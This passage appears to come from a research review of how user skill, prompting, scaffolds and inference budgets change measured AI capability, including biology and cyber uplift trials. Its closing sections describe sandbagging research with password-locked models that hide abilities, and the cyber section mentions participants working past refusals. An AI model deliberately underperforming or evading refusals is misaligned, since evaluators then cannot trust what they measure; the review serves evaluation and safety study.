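Experienced users also use the model more for work and less for personal matters, and their requests take more education to understand. When Anthropic compared users doing the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, the difference shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, purpose and country, the difference was about 4 points, so the advantage doesn't come simply from choosing a stronger model.

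Claude read each transcript and judged whether the conversation had succeeded. A transcript can show whether the user seemed to get what they asked for, but often not whether the code worked later or the advice was sound. Experienced users may also state their aims more clearly, which would make success easier to recognise. The 4 points could therefore be too high or too low.

Even if the scores are accurate, there are three possible explanations for the difference:

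- Learning: people get better at using Claude with practice.
- Early adopters: people who signed up sooner were more capable or more technical from the start.
- Dropout: people who had little success stopped using Claude, so they are missing from the long-standing group.

Dropout alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, and nobody improves. New users average 70%. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, those who remain average 73.3%. Anthropic notes that its controls rule out only simple versions of these alternative explanations, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. It would have to follow the same users over time, including those who leave, to separate learning from the other explanations.

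A second set of records shows why the success rate may be a misleading measure of skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to label about 27,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 by how skilfully the user worked with the AI, how complex the task was, and whether anything went wrong. A failure was "invisible" if the conversation appeared to end well but had not met the user's needs. The table compares the most and least fluent users, excluding two large groups of unusual conversations. The third row is the product of the first two.

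| | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 14% | 21% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Skilled users had more failures than the least fluent users, but they attempted much harder tasks and usually noticed when something went wrong. The least fluent users had more unnoticed failures, even though their tasks were easier. If Claude missed some of these unnoticed failures in Anthropic's data, it would have overrated inexperienced users in particular, and the true gap would be wider.

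Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined the labels. The model labelled a user fluent largely on the basis of behaviour in the conversation, such as refining a request or questioning an answer. That behaviour also makes failures visible. The figures therefore can't show that teaching people to push back would reduce their failures, though this is plausible.

*Agentic Interactions* studies the same ability when people instruct an AI agent to act on their behalf. It finds that people vary significantly in what it calls "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims, and that their individual characteristics help predict it. This variation matters because an agent may take many steps before its user can correct it.

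### Prompting skill and subject knowledge

A person can do well with a model because they know how to instruct it or because they know the subject. Someone who knows the subject can say what a good answer must contain, notice a mistake and explain how to fix it. That knowledge would help them with any model, and also when working without one.

In the training experiments, prompting skill is hard to separate from other skills and knowledge. Nobody had to write code in Tran and colleagues' trial, yet each standard deviation of programming experience was associated with 0.56 more problems solved out of eight, not much less than the effect of the lesson. Ma and colleagues found that participants who did not know the game Connect 4 often failed to ask for a message when the game was tied, because they had not thought of that case. A prompting expert who had never played might have left it out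 too. The questions in Kewenig and colleagues' interface would also have improved a brief written by hand, so some of the better results may reflect better planning rather than better prompting.

The picture-copying task largely removes the problem, because participants can see the target and compare each attempt with it. They need no special knowledge to tell that a tree is in the wrong place. This may be one reason ordinary people adapted so quickly, and it limits how far the result applies. Trial and error works much less well for people who can't tell whether a legal argument or a chemical procedure is correct, because they don't know which attempts to keep.

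Usage records have the reverse problem. Potts and Sudhof set out to measure skill with AI but did not measure what users knew about their subjects. A user may question an answer because they are practised with AI or because they know the answer is wrong, and the transcript looks much the same either way. Anthropic controls for the kind of task, but people doing the same kind of task can still differ in subject knowledge, as when a financial analyst and a student both ask for a company valuation.

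Studies of AI at work usually measure experience in the job rather than skill at prompting. Potts and Sudhof cite two that found larger productivity gains for novices than for experts. These findings are consistent with the evidence that skilled prompters do better. A new employee may gain more because they had more to learn, and still produce worse work than an experienced colleague using the same model.

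An experiment could separate subject knowledge from prompting skill by giving the same model and tasks to four groups: subject experts and non-experts, each with and without prompting skill. Researchers could then see what each adds and whether one can replace the other. None of the studies here has this design. The distinction also matters for trials in biology and cybersecurity, where a novice may lack both.

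### The same people on a new model

None of these studies follows the same people across a model update. Jahani and colleagues gave each model to different people, and Anthropic's comparison covers a single week. Random assignment makes the groups in the picture task comparable on average, so the experiment can show how much adaptation helped, but not whether the people who were best with DALL-E 2 would also have been best with DALL-E 3.

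It also leaves out habits people bring from an old model. The DALL-E 3 users learned that model from the start of the session. Someone who had spent a year with DALL-E 2 might have adapted faster because of that experience, or more slowly because they kept writing short prompts. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their approach too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next.

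The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who reran their participants' prompts on o3-mini, a reasoning model released after GPT-4o. The group trained to state requirements had gained 19 points with GPT-4o and gained 23 with o3-mini, while the tutorial group gained 1 and 2 points. What the trained group had learned evidently carried over to the newer model. The newer model also produced better programs from the same prompts, with scores rising by 9.7 points on average.

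Still, this tested people's finished prompts rather than their ability to write new ones, and o3-mini came from the same company as GPT-4o. Skill would have carried over to the new model if the same people still did better, by a similar margin, after everyone had revised their prompts for it.

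## Uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity

Uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity usually compare people using an AI model and the internet with people using only the internet. Companies and governments run these trials mainly to learn whether a model could help an untrained person do serious harm. Most participants are therefore novices, and laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous procedures.

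The result of an uplift trial depends on the participants as well as the model. Suppose people score 10% on a written test with the internet alone, and 25% with a model that scores 50% by itself. The measured uplift is 15 points, but it would have been 40 points if everyone had pasted each question into the model and copied its answer.

### Novices who did worse than the model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to AI models with the models working alone. The study came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, spent two months answering written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other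 47 could program, and most did a single long computing task, either with models or without. Participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with access to models could choose from several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

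On several tests, though, the models scored higher by themselves:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Practical biology research (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average) |

When the models worked alone on these tests, the researchers gave them each question with standard instructions and no worked examples, without help from a skilled prompter. Novices had up to an hour and a half for each molecular biology question, internet access and a choice of models, but they got only about half as many right as a model did alone with this plain prompt. This is the most direct sign in any of these trials that novices get less out of a model than a better user could. The true gap would be wider if an expert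 prompter could have beaten the plain prompt, which is possible.

Poor prompting is only one possible cause, because a person can also ask a good question, receive the right answer and then change it. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice in biology may not be able to tell which answer is right. If someone prompted well and received the model's answer to every molecular biology question, but then wrongly changed half of the correct answers and fixed none of the wrong ones, they would score about 25%, which matches the novices' score. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which gives this explanation some support.

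The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. The first two scores for models alone appear to come from the best model on each test, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. Participants had to choose without knowing which model was best, and they spread their questions over several. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received only a third of their messages. On the test about human pathogens, novices did about as well as the average model.

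On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices beat the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more when a question is open-ended. But this part of the study used only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them posted online, so the evidence is weak.

The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because it didn't compare good prompters with bad ones. Its software logged nearly every query, but the published analysis deals mostly with what participants wrote in their answers and notes. The participants were novices in biology rather than in prompting, and some had prompt engineering experience.

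### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A model can produce a written answer by itself, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and trained observation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

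Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five standard tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed the core of a workflow that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without them. A one-sided test found no evidence that models improved the success rate (P = 0.759). But the trial couldn't rule out a large benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had chosen the trial's size expecting about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them.

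The results for single tasks look slightly better for the models. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

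The difference in growing cells came closest to statistical significance (P = 0.059), and it passed the usual threshold among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are stages of the same few tasks and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

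### How the laboratory novices used their models

Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. It covered prompt engineering, image and document tools, and ways to deal with invented answers. Because both groups took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

The researchers kept chat logs and search histories. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but each person's total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could be an easy way to ask what had gone wrong.

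Heavier users were not reliably more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that using models well may take more prompting expertise than people had gained from the course and practice. That is plausible, but the result only weakly supports it. The confidence interval includes both slightly lower odds of success for heavier users and odds 2.7 times as high. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, because someone who keeps getting bad answers may send more prompts than someone who gets a good one at once.

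The chat logs suggest that the models were partly at fault. They gave participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models first requested materials sooner than those without, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A more skilled user might have caught these errors or worked around them, but better wording alone may not have been enough.

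Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some of what these novices lacked was probably easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would limit how much any text prompt could help.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, later wrote about its lessons for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Righetti writes that such trials measure a combination of a model's greatest capability and people's ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial could therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with the same models. Righetti still thinks it suggests a lower risk from AI in biology than most experts had inferred from written tests. Righetti adds that future trials need to solve several problems, including how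 to teach novices to get the most from new models.

### A ten-person pilot and a test of written protocols

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

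Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the job on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In an early version, volunteers used a model that could talk and watch through a camera, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's long replies slowed people down. When volunteers got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include helping them write another prompt. The final results for the ChatGPT group may therefore reflect some of the staff's prompting skill as well as the volunteers'.

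Studies of written work have found much larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote a protocol, the detailed instructions for an experiment. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with models as for people with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The gain in success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 10% do, this odds ratio implies that 34% succeed with one, and if 50% do, it implies 82%.

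Much of the difference between the written and practical results is probably because a model can write most of a protocol by itself, but a person has to carry out every step in the laboratory.

The institute has also run its own laboratory studies, in which novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind. In both cases, people apparently chose how much to use the model, so even a clear link would not prove that more use leads to success. Determined people may both ask more questions and work harder.

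### Novices and technical users in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cybersecurity trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers divided 157 people into groups with and without AI models. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, and its participants included novices and people with some technical background. They worked through three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks.

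On the easiest chain, access to models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast.

Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant, and a difference between two gains is harder to measure than either gain. If the 157 people had been split evenly into four groups, and about half had completed the chain, the 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would have a margin of error of about 31 points. The trial therefore can't establish which of them benefited more.

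Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that the models gave people some basic skills, or simply the motivation to continue.

Half of the participants with models had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Getting past a refusal can take prompting skill, so a trial with safeguards on also partly measures that skill. Hong and colleagues instead used models without the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so their trial came closer to testing how useful the models' help was.

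### Who gains more

If novices gain most from a model, the main danger is that many more people could attempt something harmful, whereas larger gains for experts would help a smaller number of people who were already closer to succeeding.

Novices have more to learn from a model, which can tell them things that experts already know. The cybersecurity results fit this view, as do the workplace studies in which less experienced employees gained more. Experts may also have little room to improve on an easy task. If 95% of them can already complete it, a model can raise their success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

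Hong and colleagues argue that experts' subject knowledge helps them use a model well. Novices may not know what to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and defences, adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Some direct evidence supports this side, but it is old. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological threat, some of them with GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. These gains were not statistically significant, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

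More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 on a planning task with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant gain. Experts can evidently benefit a great deal, but this doesn't show that novices would have benefited less.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had scores for both groups. That doesn't settle the question either, because the experts had no models and much less time than the novices, only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

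The two sides can both be right, depending on what researchers measure. Suppose a job has five steps that must all succeed, and a model raises a novice's chance at each step from 30% to 50% and an expert's from 80% to 90%. The novice gains twice as many percentage points at each step. But the novice's chance of finishing the whole job rises only from 0.24% to 3.1%, a gain of about 3 percentage points, while the expert's rises from 33% to 59%, a gain of 26. The novice still gains far more as a ratio, because the novice's chance of finishing increases 13-fold and the expert's less than doubles.

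This may partly explain why novices in the RAND trial gained most at the start of each chain and still couldn't finish the harder ones. I expect experts to gain more in absolute terms on long and difficult jobs, but none of the laboratory trials included experts to test this.

### Trials with newer models

Uplift trials take so long that the models they test are out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The models in the RAND trial, published in May 2026, included o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from the first half of 2025.

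Models can change during a trial. Righetti counted four major releases in the eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39, so they had little time to adjust to it, and the results combine older and newer models. Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial from Amazon, which tested a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift before its release. Participants with limited education in the relevant subject wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

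Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four domains, the radiological one. Yet some plans in the other domains had instructions rated equal to an expert's. A few participants could have gotten much more from the model than the rest, but differences in subject knowledge or luck could also explain this.

The trial also measured separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. To measure help with improvement, one group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on another day. No group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from having more time.

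None of these trials randomly varied prompting skill. A researcher could do this by adding a third group that gets the same models, plus either much more training in prompting or help from an experienced prompter. Comparing the two groups with models would then show how much prompting skill or help adds.

Such a trial would need a task that is not too difficult. If 5% of ordinary users succeed and better prompting doubles that to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an easier task, where better prompting raises success from 50% to 65%, about 170 per group would be enough. The laboratory trial gave 77 people access to models and cost $1.9 million.

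## Experiments on how much elicitation changes a measured capability

In elicitation experiments, evaluators change the prompt, the scaffold or the inference budget, or give the model a little more training, whereas the uplift trials varied whether people had a model at all.

### Improvements measured in training compute

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, since five points on a mathematics test may represent more progress than ten on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It says how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. If C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a plain model of the same family would need to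 match the improved score, then

CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a family of models gains 10 points on a test for every tenfold increase in training compute. A prompt that adds 7 points then helps as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, so its gain is about 5. A prompt that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20. On a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, adding 7 points is a gain of about 25. A large gain can therefore mean that the technique helps a lot, or that extra training helps little on that test.

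Davidson and colleagues worked from scores in other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. Many of these figures are lower limits. For example, Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain is therefore more than 20, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

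| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
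| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Four of these five techniques also use much more computation per answer, so part of their benefit may come from the extra computation. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and the figures are for models from 2023 or earlier. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, for instance, improves models much less if they already reason before they answer.

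### What a better scaffold adds

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked how much scaffolds helped on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. It compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold outside developers had built. The minimal scaffold was a simple ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool.

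The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. If that increase is relative, a model that completed 40% of tasks in the minimal scaffold would complete about 56% in the better one. In the past, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who used only the minimal scaffold would have measured capabilities at least one model generation behind what other developers could already achieve.

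The two lines later began to converge. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, perhaps because they plan and recover from errors on their own. Alternatively, the best agents may have had little room left to improve on SWE-bench, or developers may not yet have built scaffolds suited to the newest models. UK AISI could not tell these explanations apart. The comparison may also overstate how much the better scaffolds help, because picking the best of many after seeing their scores favours those that happen to suit this benchmark.

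A result from September 2026 shows that a scaffold can still make a very large difference. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports scores for the same model in two scaffolds. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

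| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard scaffold to the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the Standard scaffold but almost nothing in the Provider Adapter, where the model was already close to a perfect score. The scaffolds differ in more than one way, so the scores don't show whether the preserved reasoning or the condensing helped more. These games may also be an extreme case, because a model that forgets what it worked out about the rules has to work it out again.

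### Larger inference budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens or steps an agent may use, to keep tests affordable. For years these limits seemed to have little effect on results. Most models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mainly made the tests more expensive.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that this was changing with models released from November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the scaffold's loop. AISI used compaction, which condenses earlier material, to fit these long histories into a model's limited context, and Irregular used a similar method.

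Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration of what this could mean, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds

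(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points.

The model would reach a success rate of about 10% with 4 million tokens, 16% with 8 million and 21% with 16 million. Each doubling would add the same 5.4 points, but going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million more tokens per attempt, while going from 25 to 50 million takes 25 million more. The pattern must eventually end, since no success rate can pass 100%.

A single long attempt is still cheap. With the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But repeated runs add up. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

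### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator could also split 50 million tokens into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. The benefit depends on how the 5% success rate is distributed across tasks. If every attempt at every task has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, 25 attempts at each task will still solve only that 5%.

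Some tasks need a single long attempt. A human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Repeated 2-million-token attempts would presumably all have ended in the early stages.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two ways of using a compute budget. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each condition. Separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions in medicine and other academic subjects. They helped least in environments that changed as the model worked, such as software projects, where a new attempt discards earlier progress.

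### Budgets outside cybersecurity

AISI found similar gains on two software benchmarks, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. An agent that gives medical advice has no comparable check. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

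A small token budget can make models look slower to improve as well as weaker. Evaluators often summarise a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. At an 80% success rate on cyber tasks, AISI put the horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

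Averages like these hide some losses. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a stronger model won't necessarily keep doing everything the old one did.

### Whether budget matters more than wording

None of these experiments varied both budget and wording. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same scaffold and prompts so that the set-up would not cause differences between models. AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of their gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, though models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used long budgets. Their samples were also too small to estimate the success rate at any one budget precisely.

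A rough comparison with the earlier prompt studies suggests that budget probably matters more than the choice between two sensible prompts when a current model works on a long task whose result it can check. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added about 3 points for two OpenAI reasoning models. Rewriting a transferred prompt raised o3's score by 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent works through many steps. In AISI's illustration, a 25-fold increase in budget adds 25 points.

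However, a budget of 50 million tokens does not help if a bad prompt makes the model stop after 1 million. OpenAI warns that conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra stop work early. McFadyen and colleagues dealt with early stopping partly by prompting the model after each answer to refine it or try a substantially different approach, and they allowed up to 999 submissions. Their budget results therefore include the effect of this well-chosen instruction, and they did not run the experiment without it.

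Scores also depend on the feedback a model gets after each submission. In one condition, the researchers told the model only that its answer had been saved, while in the other they told it whether the answer was right and ended the attempt at the first fully correct one. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on one of the software benchmarks and on Humanity's Last Exam. On a test with short answers, this feedback also lets a model keep guessing until it succeeds.

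Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the task. Someone breaking into a network can see whether a password worked, but someone with a written plan for a biology experiment usually has to do the experiment to find out whether the plan works.

Spending more also takes much less skill than writing a better prompt. If the model can check its own results, a novice with a large budget might get some of what once required an expert, but otherwise the user still has to recognise a wrong answer.

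### The hardest cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that left the model to work out for itself how to do a long task. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, modelled on a company's network. It has stronger security controls and, unlike earlier AISI ranges, no weakness planted by the designers for models to find.

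GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of repeatability, but the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

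Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time and cost per success of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With a limit of 24 hours per run, fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have succeeded, and the model would have looked unreliable even though all its completed runs succeeded.

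These figures measure how much work the models did but leave out the human work of preparing the scaffold and instructions. A comparison between models can't show how much the scaffold or the instructions contributed. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Astra models can devise and carry out an attack when given only a high-level goal. That suggests a skilled operator did not need to guide them through it. The models planned their own experiments and built their own tools, work that a scaffold or a detailed prompt might once have had to organise.

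GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as Thesis9 reports, AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

To learn how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers need cases where they know the ability is there. They can create such a case by training a model to hide an ability. They train a password-locked model on examples that have correct answers when the prompt includes a password and wrong answers when it doesn't. The model then performs well only for someone who knows the password.

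Other evaluators then try to recover the ability without the password, and the researchers can calculate how much of it they recovered. Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly with the password and 25% without it. A prompt that raises the score without the password to 55% has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or three-quarters. Ordinary evaluations don't allow this calculation, because nobody knows the model's best possible score.

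*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a tougher version of the password-locked model, called the circuit-broken model. It is trained further so that its internal representations, as well as its words, change when the password is missing. Its makers expect this to make the hidden ability harder to recover. Prefilling the start of such a model's reply brings back part of the ability without extra training or solved examples.

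How much hidden ability prompting can recover depends on the task. In *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code.

Answer length may explain much of this difference. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so the prompt has to overcome the model's trained habit only once. A short program may take 200 tokens, and the model can revert to the habit at any of them. If the prompt had an independent 99% chance of working at each token, the whole program would come out right only about 13% of the time. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the habit, so it does not depend on a prompt's influence lasting through the whole answer.

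*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow part of the subject. The demonstrations probably did not simply teach the model the skill, since they did not cover most of what it could do afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, often recovered the ability without demonstrations, but less reliably.

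Fine-tuning is therefore a valuable check when a prompt fails, provided the evaluator can change the model's weights or has a developer who will do it. An evaluator who can only prompt the model will be less sure whether a poor result reflects the model's capability, particularly when the task requires a long answer.

These artificial cases can mislead in either direction. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on purpose because of their own goals or reasoning. Circuit-broken models may be harder to unlock than an ordinary model that nobody trained to resist and that underperforms because the evaluator wrote a weak prompt. Tests on these artificial cases therefore show which techniques can fail, but not how often they fail on normal models. UK AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform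 when told to, but its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

### Scaffolds, answer formats and safety scores

Evaluators also measure how a model tends to behave, for example whether it gives biased answers or agrees with users who are wrong. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scores on such measures change when the model's set-up changes. The main experiment scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct agent, a group of agents working together, and a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines their replies.

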